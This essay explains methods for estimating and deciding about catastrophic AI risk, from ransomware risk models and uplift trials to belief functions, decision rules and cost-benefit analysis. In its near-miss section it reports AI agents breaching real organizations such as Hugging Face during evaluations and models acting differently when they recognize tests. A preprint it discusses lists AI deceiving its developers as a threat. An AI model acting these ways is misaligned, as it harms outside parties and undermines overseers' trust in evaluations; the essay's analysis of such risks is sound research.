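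Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and answered again. The ransomware model required up to 50 answers from each person, so the researchers used the group of experts only for that one. For the other eight risk models, they had a language model play five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

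Finally, a computer simulation chose an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. Each run used only one person's estimates, so the simulation kept the connection between a person's answers that Bates's simulation lost.

With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models, most for amateur phishing. It rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both sets. In some models the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making each attack more likely to succeed.

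Expected damage fell in two models, large-company ransomware and state espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. Narrowing a range with a long upper tail lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same, so some of the apparent fall is not an effect of AI.

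On the one model that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, the increase in total damage implied by the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase implied by the simulated ones. However, one human expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure three times lower, which would mean that AI hindered the attackers.

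Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers get past every safeguard built into the AI, and they didn't model how defenders would respond. They also expect damage per attack to have a long tail of rare catastrophes, which experts find hard to account for when estimating an average.

A further limitation matters more for extinction. The models multiply an existing rate of attacks, so if nobody attempts a certain kind of attack today, the estimated risk is zero no matter how much AI would help attackers. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium-processing plant.

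Ransomware attacks happen every week, so analysts can spot when a ransomware risk model's predictions are wrong. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses stay flat, analysts know they need to revise it. They concede that there is still little data on harm directly linked to AI. A legislator could require companies and insurers to report the missing figures, such as the number of failed attacks, and could have a better model within a few years.

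### One input from a laboratory

Uplift is the factor by which access to AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The ransomware model used experts' guesses for uplift, but researchers can sometimes measure it. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices. They estimated an uplift of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose a model of biological attacks by novices puts expected deaths at 100 a year without AI, and AI changes only the chance of success. With AI, the estimate would be 140 deaths a year, but anything from 74 to 262, a 3.5-fold range, would fit the trial's results. Because that range includes 100, the trial doesn't settle whether AI helped the novices, made no difference or hindered them. Quoting only the 1.4-fold increase as proof of danger overstates the result, as does saying the trial showed that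 AI gives no help.

A larger trial would narrow the interval, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, raising the bottom of the interval to 1 would take about 540 participants, which is expensive but possible. The trial would measure only one factor, since AI might also change how many people attempt an attack. It would also provide little evidence about models later than those it tested, which in Hong and colleagues' trial were from mid-2025.

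Companies have had to decide without waiting for such results. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards is a reasonable response to an interval that includes both 0.74 and 2.62, but companies can do it without knowing the risk.

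### What insurers can price

The ransomware model describes a crime that people already commit. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is about disasters that nobody has seen or even imagined. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver knows what liver damage looks like and needs to learn only how often the drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues argue that, for advanced AI, analysts can't yet list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate.

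They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise regularly. In a simple version of their mathematics, catastrophes occur at random, at some average rate, and each causes a random loss. The expected loss per year is the rate times the average loss. A type of catastrophe that occurs once every 50 years on average, with an average loss of $20 billion, would add $400 million to the expected loss per year.

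Their precedent is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers about hypothetical terrorist attacks. In the 2024 version, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the instructions specify the amount of explosive and the wind speed. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

Insurers can do this because they know which buildings and employers they cover. But the Atlanta question specified the attack and insurers had to estimate only its cost, so it doesn't show that they can estimate how likely such an attack is. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both. For a new kind of AI disaster, the probability is harder to estimate than the cost, and underwriters have no more past cases to draw on than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had.

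The scenarios can mislead in either direction. The total may be too low because it omits catastrophes that nobody has imagined. But a detailed story, like a chain of argument, can make a catastrophe seem too likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and underwriters to stay independent. They also argue that the process can reduce excessive pessimism, because underwriters must put a probability on each specific story rather than on a general sense of dread.

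The proposal is most useful for bounded disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a region. An insurer that charges too little to cover these will lose money and raise its prices, and it can limit what it pays under each policy. Insurers could not correct their prices this way for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### What near misses and quiet years can show

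In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations during tests. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported in July. None of these incidents was a global catastrophe, but engineers learn from near misses as well as accidents.

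When an event has never happened, a simple rule gives an upper limit on its probability. If every trial carries the same independent chance p of disaster, the chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on p is about

3 / n

A thousand safe trials are compatible with a risk of up to 0.3% per trial. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take three million safe trials. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation limit would take three billion flight hours without a failure, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts instead.

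Near misses are more common than disasters, but counting them does not necessarily lower the upper limit on the estimated risk of disaster. Suppose that 100,000 test runs produce 30 breaches, none of which causes serious harm. Breaches occur in 0.03% of runs, and by the rule of three, up to about 10% of breaches might cause serious harm. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of about three in 100,000 runs, the same limit the rule gives for 100,000 runs without serious harm when breaches are not counted.

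They do show that the first step toward harm is possible, which a skeptic might have doubted. They also show investigators what to study next. If security teams can test separately how often a breach like the one at Hugging Face would spread to a hospital or a power company, they can replace the 10% with a better estimate. Reactor assessments become more precise in the same way, as analysts collect data on each step.

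The incidents are hard to count. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700, and the agents were not 1,200 independent trials. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many similar tests ended without a breach. Once Anthropic had corrected its evaluations, its earlier breaches could no longer be used to estimate how often the corrected evaluations would fail.

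The rule also assumes that the trials are comparable. A generator that started reliably last year is much the same machine this year, but an AI company may replace its best model within months. A million safe conversations with the old model are weak evidence that a new one is safe if the new one can do things the old one could not. If nobody knows how similar the two models are, the cautious choice is to restart the count from zero, and the company may release another model before the count gets very high.

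Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even an enormous number of safe test results does not put an upper bound on the risk after release.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety for the same reasons. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on how common they are. But twenty years without one would still allow an annual chance of about 15% by this rule, and attackers had no capable AI to help them for most of those years.

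### The same method applied to loss of control

An unreviewed preprint posted in June 2026 uses these engineering tools to estimate the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It joins a fault tree of causes to an event tree of consequences in a bow-tie diagram centered on loss of control. The causes are six threats, such as AI that deceives its developers. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, each with some chance of failing. A simulation of 1,000 runs gives a 12.8% chance of losing control, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

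Multiplying each threat's central probability by the failure rates of its barriers and adding the six results gives 12.4%, almost the same as the simulation's answer. The simulation adds only the interval, which is much too narrow because, like Bates's simulation, it draws its inputs independently, including the 23 on the left side, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. Setting every input to the low end of the preprint's own ranges gives 4.3%, and setting every input to the high end gives 30%.

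The preprint takes its inputs from the kind of estimates described in earlier sections. It puts the chance that alignment techniques fail at 45%, citing Carlsmith's 40% for his third step, the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the total existential risk from unaligned AI, and the AI Impacts survey. It bases the failure rate for confining an AI partly on role-playing games in which one person, pretending to be an AI, tries to talk another into letting it out. The preprint reports that its result agrees with expert estimates, but those estimates went into the calculation, so the agreement is not independent evidence that 12.8% is right.

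The preprint's arithmetic also doesn't support its reassuring conclusion that safeguards would prevent most of the harm if humans lost control. It puts the expected severity of the consequences in that case at 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, but its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the result is about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six different consequences.

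The branch that ends in human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction has three final barriers. The preprint gives a global emergency shutdown of AI a 70% chance of failing, emergency isolation 65%, and international enforcement 50%. Together with the 12.8%, these imply about a 2.9% chance of reaching that outcome. Technicians can measure a backup generator's failure rate by starting it a thousand times, but there are no trial data behind the 70% because nobody has ever attempted a global emergency shutdown of AI.

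## Stating what is not known without a single probability

A single probability, such as the preprint's 70%, does not show how little evidence supports it. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants experts to report how much they don't know along with their estimates. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) introduces the idea with a six-sided die. Someone who has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, has to say how likely a star is on the next roll.

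One of the die's three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability if the hidden sides are like the visible ones. But the evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides, so it supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars. He calls this upper limit, 4/6, plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from not knowing what is on the hidden sides. If someone looked at them, belief, probability and plausibility would all become the same number.

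Belief and plausibility come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which can describe ordinary probabilities, complete ignorance or a mixture of them, as Denœux explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018). The theory treats missing evidence differently from ordinary probability. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury then has an 80% belief in his guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to accuse the right man.

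Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet of numbers that add up to one:

[C, N, I] = [evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, ignorance]

Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N, which is everything the evidence does not rule out. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C / (C + N).

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 33% | 67% |
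| Well-informed expert: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Poorly informed expert: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |
| Possible skeptic: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Possible concerned participant: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 25% | 99.9% |

Both experts in the table give a 25% chance of catastrophe. One knows everything relevant and thinks the outcome is like a draw from a pack of cards. The other has almost no evidence in either direction. A lawmaker who hears only "25%" can't tell them apart.

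The last two rows show how the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 follow-up study, whose initial probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could have held the same belief. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't claim this happened. He thinks the arguments each group gave suggest that their beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them the questions that would establish whether they did.

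Lohn's formula for probability is the weakest part of the scheme. It assumes that what the expert doesn't know would resemble the little they do know, which is a strong assumption when ignorance makes up 99.6% of the triplet. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would be equally justified, and would make the poorly informed expert's probability about 50%. The formula also fails when an expert has no evidence against catastrophe. The triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] represents weak evidence and a great deal of ignorance, but C / (C + N) gives a probability of 100%.

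### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the experts mean ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32, which is higher than either expert's because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. The lack of evidence against it also makes the combined plausibility 1.

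If the experts instead mean that they have no ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies to find where they agree and where they conflict:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst throws out the conflict and rescales the rest. Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042, and plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 0.03 and plausibility rises to 0.32.

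The same two opinions have now produced beliefs of 0.03, 0.042 and 0.32. The results diverge much further with more experts. If ten experts each assign 15% to catastrophe and leave the other 85% uncommitted, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of about 80%. If they assign that 85% to no catastrophe instead, the rule gives about three in 100 million.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but people who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. If the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance, the experts' beliefs fall to 0.045 and 0.06. Pooling combines these into 0.052, while Dempster's rule gives 0.078, which is higher than either expert's belief.

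Lohn concedes that having several rules that can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers is an important shortcoming. He also concedes that the inputs are still guesses and may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them. He wants the method mainly to improve how people think and talk about risk.

Policymakers hardly need the arithmetic for that purpose. Lohn recommends that they keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. If a witness says "10%" and then answers "weak" to both questions, the committee learns something important that the 10% alone doesn't show, which is that the witness considers the evidence weak either way.

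Plausibility should be used with more caution, because it is high for anything that nobody has studied, and Lohn expects that high figures may motivate more aggressive policy. If nobody has tested a new compound, the plausibility that it is deadly is close to 1. That is a good reason to test the compound before selling it, but it does not show that the compound is dangerous.

### Ranges, and the evidence behind them

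A simpler way to express ignorance is to give a range. In an example from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator puts the chance that a model gives inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of giving a single figure such as 40%. The evaluator thinks the error is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip, but makes no claim about where the probability lies within that range.

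The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he explains that a range from 1.99% to 2% is almost as good as a known probability, while a range from 1% to 99% is close to knowing nothing. In the die example, belief and plausibility are the two ends of such a range, but Lohn warns that they may not be once an analyst has combined the judgments of experts who contradict each other.

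The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that a range doesn't help anyone who has to choose what to do. Their main case is from 2011, when President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama complained that these probabilities "disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

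Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns that look identical, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. As with the sound and cracked ferries, the chance of drawing red is the mean, here 60%. Adding a second 80% urn would raise it to 67%. They conclude that a range always implies a single number, whether or not anyone states it. Four of the estimates Obama heard, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, average 69%, well above his 50/50.

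Sunstein doubts that there is always a probability worth acting on. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who remarked that a political scientist could surely be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it. Economists reply that people's choices reveal probabilities even when people don't state any. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also reveal probabilities through their choices when they meet cars and strangers, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

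Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument is sound once someone has decided how credible each part of the range is. The urn example specifies this, but for AI, people disagree about how much weight to give the skeptics and the concerned group, so the single number depends on the judgment that the range was meant to leave open.

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that analysts who give a probability should separately state their confidence in it, meaning how good its basis is. They divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of views that reasonable people hold, and how far new information is likely to change the estimate. They gave 223 national security professionals hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound with a 60% or 75% chance of holding hostages, and varied what the analysts said about each part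 of confidence. All three parts affected how the professionals judged the decisions.

Confidence can matter even when the probability is very high. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was surely part of a weapons program, but that he had low confidence in this judgment because the CIA couldn't find the program's other parts. Bush decided not to bomb it. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that his policy of striking first required an imminent threat, and that he found a strike difficult to justify on such limited evidence. Many people feel the same about laws that restrict others, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments give reasons.

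Estimates of extinction risk from AI rate low on the first two kinds of confidence, because they rest on little direct evidence and informed people disagree enormously about them. They may also be slow to change, since resolving even one of the best cruxes from the 2023 follow-up study would barely narrow the gap between its two groups.

### One table, several rules

Suppose that a legislature can choose no law, a light law or a strict law, and that AI will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. The numbers below are invented and share one arbitrary unit. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice in the same situation.

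| Choice | Cost of the law | Further loss if AI is dangerous | Total if AI is dangerous | Regret if AI is safe | Regret if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 780 |
| Light law | 1 | 800 | 801 | 1 | 581 |
| Strict law | 20 | 200 | 220 | 20 | 0 |

If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected costs are:

No law: 1,000p

Light law: 1 + 800p

Strict law: 20 + 200p

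Passing no law costs the least when p is below 0.5%, the light law from there to about 3.2%, and the strict law above that. A legislator therefore doesn't need to know p exactly. If every credible estimate lies between 4% and 12%, she can vote for the strict law without deciding which estimate is right.

But if the estimates run from 0.1% to 12%, any of the three choices could be best. At 0.1%, the expected costs of no law, the light law and the strict law are 1, 1.8 and 20.2, so she should pass nothing. At 2% they are 20, 17 and 24, which favors the light law, and at 12% they are 120, 97 and 44, which favors the strict one. If she uses the midpoint of the range, about 6%, she should choose the strict law. If she considers the 0.1% estimate four times as credible as the 12% one, her weighted average is about 2.5% and she should choose the light law.

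Several decision rules use no probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, she compares the worst result of each choice. These are 1,000, 801 and 220, so she picks the strict law. Under the minimax-regret rule, she compares the largest regret each choice could bring. These are 780, 581 and 20, so she picks the strict law again. The 20 is what she would have spent on the strict law if the danger turned out not to exist.

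Another rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is meant for people who find the worst-case rule too pessimistic. They choose a degree of pessimism between 0 and 1 and use it to weight the worst result of each choice against the best. In this table, though, the degree of pessimism plays the same role as p in the formulas above, so a legislator who sets it at 2% will choose the light law, just like a colleague who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI is dangerous. She doesn't have to state a probability, but she still has to pick a number, with even less guidance about what it should be.

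She could also treat every possibility as equally likely. With two possibilities, p is 50%, which strongly favors the strict law. But she could just as well list 31 ways for AI to be safe and one for it to be dangerous, which would make p about 3.1% and favor the light law. Denœux gives an example in which an investor using this rule changes stocks after learning whether there is life on Mars, only because someone had split one economic scenario into two, one with Martians and one without.

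The regret rule has a different flaw. In another of Denœux's examples, an investor prefers one stock to a second until a broker offers a third. She doesn't want the third stock, but it would do extremely well in one scenario, which raises her possible regret about the other two and makes her switch to the second. In the same way, an amendment that nobody intends to pass could change which of the remaining bills the rule selects. This can't happen between the three choices in the table, because the strict law does so much better than the others if AI is dangerous.

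### Can any imaginable disaster dictate policy?

The worst-case rule led to a sensible choice in the table partly because the strict law cost only 20. If that law cost 400, its total cost if AI is dangerous would be 600, still less than the light law's 801, so the rule would still select the strict law. But by expected cost, the strict law would be worth passing only if p were above about 66%. The regret rule would select the light law, because it gives at least some weight to what a law costs if AI turns out to be safe.

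Critics' more basic objection is that anyone who can describe a bad enough disaster, including one caused by the law itself, can use such rules to get the policy they want. Suppose someone points out that either law might drive AI development to a country with careless developers, who then cause a loss of 1,000 that would not have happened otherwise. The worst results are now 1,000 with no law, 1,001 with the light law and 1,020 with the strict law. The worst-case rule and the regret rule both select no law. The new scenario reversed the decision without anyone saying how likely it was. The Cato Institute's *paralyzing principle* objects that precaution of this kind "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

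AI is also just one of several possible disasters. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic and whose probabilities nobody knows. If it follows the worst-case rule, it may spend everything it has on the first hazard and have nothing left for ordinary dangers, even ones with a 90% chance of happening. It would also give up any benefits the hazardous activities might have brought. He expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

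Defenders of the worst-case rule reply that they never meant it to apply everywhere. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense mainly when three conditions all hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares little about the gains that caution gives up, and the alternatives could end in something unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that only credible threats count. A legislator could use this requirement to dismiss far-fetched threats, whether from AI or from the law.

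This reply works, but it brings probability back in. As Sunstein points out, dismissing a threat as not credible means saying that its probability is very low. The legislator no longer has to decide whether the probability is 2% or 6%, but she still has to decide whether it is high enough to take seriously. That question is easier, and many people who disagree about the numbers could agree on the answer.

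Some economists object that the worst-case rule makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse, because it would have them refuse a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. Sunstein replies that this example gives the probabilities, while the rule is for people who don't have them. But he grants that the objection has force when people know a range for the probability. If p were certain to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, no law would have the lowest expected cost throughout the range, but a legislator following the worst-case rule would still pass the strict one.

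For AI, the most disputed condition is that caution gives up little. Whether someone can accept the worst-case rule depends on whether they think a strict law would only delay some products by a year or would delay cures for major diseases. Gardiner judged in 2006 that genetically modified crops met Rawls's conditions. Sunstein now finds that example badly out of date and points to the cheap food that a worst-case rule might have denied to very poor people. He still concludes that strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among the examples.

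## What different probabilities imply for costs and benefits

Government economists have a routine way of weighing what caution gives up against what it protects. They put both in dollars and compare expected costs and benefits. For a law that makes a disaster less likely,

expected benefit = fall in the probability of the disaster × value of what the disaster would destroy

When the disaster would kill people, the last term requires a dollar value for lives.

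### What a statistical life is worth

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts from what people would pay to make their own lives slightly safer. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their chance of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. Economists therefore say that the value of a statistical life is $10 million. They often infer these amounts from real choices, such as what people pay for smoke detectors.

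The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the health department's figure as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

Agencies can also decline to use such values. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air, according to Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for valuing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that abandoning it would undermine the case for every health and safety regulation.

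### A law that costs $100 billion

About 340 million people live in the United States. At $14.2 million each, their lives come to about $4.8 quadrillion. A law that costs $100 billion once, and has no other drawback, therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of human extinction by

$100 billion / $4.8 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 48,000

The health department's range would put the break-even point anywhere from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 73,000.

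If the total risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, the law has to remove about 0.55% of that risk to pay for itself. If the total is 3%, the median AI expert's estimate, the law has to remove about 0.07% of it. But if the total is one in a million, removing all of it would be worth only $4.8 billion, which is less than the law would cost.

Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should therefore oppose the law, however it is designed. For anyone whose estimate falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, the exact probability matters much less than how much the law would reduce the risk. Even at 0.38%, the law would need to remove only about 1/180 of the risk to justify its cost. A committee would learn more by asking whether the law can do that than by trying to settle which estimate is right.

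### Why the example is too easy

The $4.8 quadrillion is about 170 years of American economic output, and nobody could pay it. The value of a statistical life is estimated from small changes in risk, and the EPA warns that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. EPA rules typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year.

This objection is weak against the $100 billion law, which would cost each American about $294 and improve their chance of survival by 1 in 48,000, because people make trades of that size. It is much stronger against multiplying $14.2 million by a large probability. By that method, a law that eliminated a 25% risk would be worth $3.55 million to each person, which is more than most people will ever own.

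Timing also matters because the law costs money now, while the 0.38% risk covers the period to 2100. Kearsley reports values at discount rates of 3% and 7% and assumes that the value of a statistical life grows by about 1.1% a year. If extinction would come in fifty years, the law would have to cut its probability by about 1 in 19,000 at the 3% rate and about 1 in 2,900 at the 7% rate, which is about 9% of a 0.38% risk.

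The biggest weakness is the $100 billion figure. A strict law might slow the whole economy, since AI could raise productivity almost everywhere. If it lowered annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point for ten years, the United States would lose about $1.6 trillion of output in that decade. Lowering growth by one percentage point would cost about $16 trillion. The table shows, without discounting, what share of the total risk the law would then have to remove.

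| Total risk of extinction | Law costs $100 billion | Law costs $1.6 trillion | Law costs $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.008% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0.07% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 0.38% | 0.55% | 8.7% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 21% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |
| One in a million | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |

The most expensive law would have to remove 11% of the risk to justify its cost if the probability is 3%, and 87% if it is 0.38%. Only the 11% reduction is a plausible aim for a strict law.

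### The risk a law would remove

All these calculations use the fall in the probability of extinction. A p(doom), which already allows for the policies a forecaster expects, doesn't provide that. A legislator needs a difference:

P(catastrophe without the law) − P(catastrophe with the law)

A p(doom) can be much smaller or much larger than the amount by which a law would reduce the risk. The woman in an earlier example has a p(doom) of 5%, but she estimates that strict rules would lower the risk from 17% to 2%, a cut of 15 percentage points, or three times her p(doom). A colleague might put the risk at 25% but have no reason to vote for the same rules, because he thinks the danger will come from developers the rules don't cover and that passing them would change nothing.

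A law's benefits also exclude any risk reduction that would have happened without it. If a law requires tests that every major developer already runs, it adds paperwork but doesn't reduce the risk, however high that risk is.

It could even increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor claim in AI as Normal Technology that restricting AI development probably would, although they leave the argument for a later essay. One way this could happen is that development moves abroad. Suppose a law makes AI development half as dangerous at home, but a share m of it moves to a country where it is three times as dangerous as it was at home before the law. Compared with the original risk, the new risk is

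0.5 × (1 − m) + 3 × m = 0.5 + 2.5m

The law reduces the risk only if m is less than 20%. If a quarter of development moves, the law raises the risk by an eighth. These numbers are invented, and an estimate of p(doom) would not help replace any of them with real ones.

The expected benefit of a law can be calculated even when it is uncertain whether the law would help or harm. If there is a 60% chance that the law cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount, the expected cut is 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. That still justifies spending $100 billion. With even odds, the expected benefit is zero.

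### How much risk is growth worth?

Restricting AI is expensive mainly because AI might make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for that wealth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says both numbers are illustrative.

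Society should use the AI until one more year of it costs more in expected lives than it adds in income. If g is the growth rate and δ the annual risk, that point comes when

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = g / δ

The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10% / 1%, or 10. Society should therefore continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

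How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Suppose first that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility). The ratio then rises only with the logarithm of income, so people must become 55 times richer for it to reach 10. That takes 40 years, during which the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is below the ratio's starting value of 6, and society should never start.

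Many economists think extra income loses its value faster than this. They describe the speed with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit, however high income gets. With an annual risk of 1%, society should then use the AI for only four and a half years, until people are 57% richer, and accept a total risk of 4%.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In two of its columns, AI also halves death rates, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

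| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite income justifies little existential risk, but longer life justifies much more because people are then trading one chance of dying against another. The same comparison applies to a law that delays AI. If AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would raise the average person's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points, more than the superforecasters' whole estimate of extinction risk. This somewhat overstates the harm of delay, since the people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, while extinction would also kill children.

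The exact probability matters far more here than for the $100 billion law. With 10% growth and no medical gains, the AI experts' 3% is acceptable if γ is 2 and unacceptable if γ is 3. The AI safety leaders' median of 25%, which includes disempowerment, is acceptable at those values only if AI greatly lengthens life. But Jones compares adopting AI with never having it, and few bills propose giving it up forever. He also notes that in his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows as acceptable.

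Giving later generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones does this, the acceptable risk for infinite income at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. If AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because those later generations would live longer too. Few people would accept a 91% chance of extinction for any reason, so this result is better evidence that the model is flawed than that such a risk is acceptable.

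### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI regardless and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. His motivating example is Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

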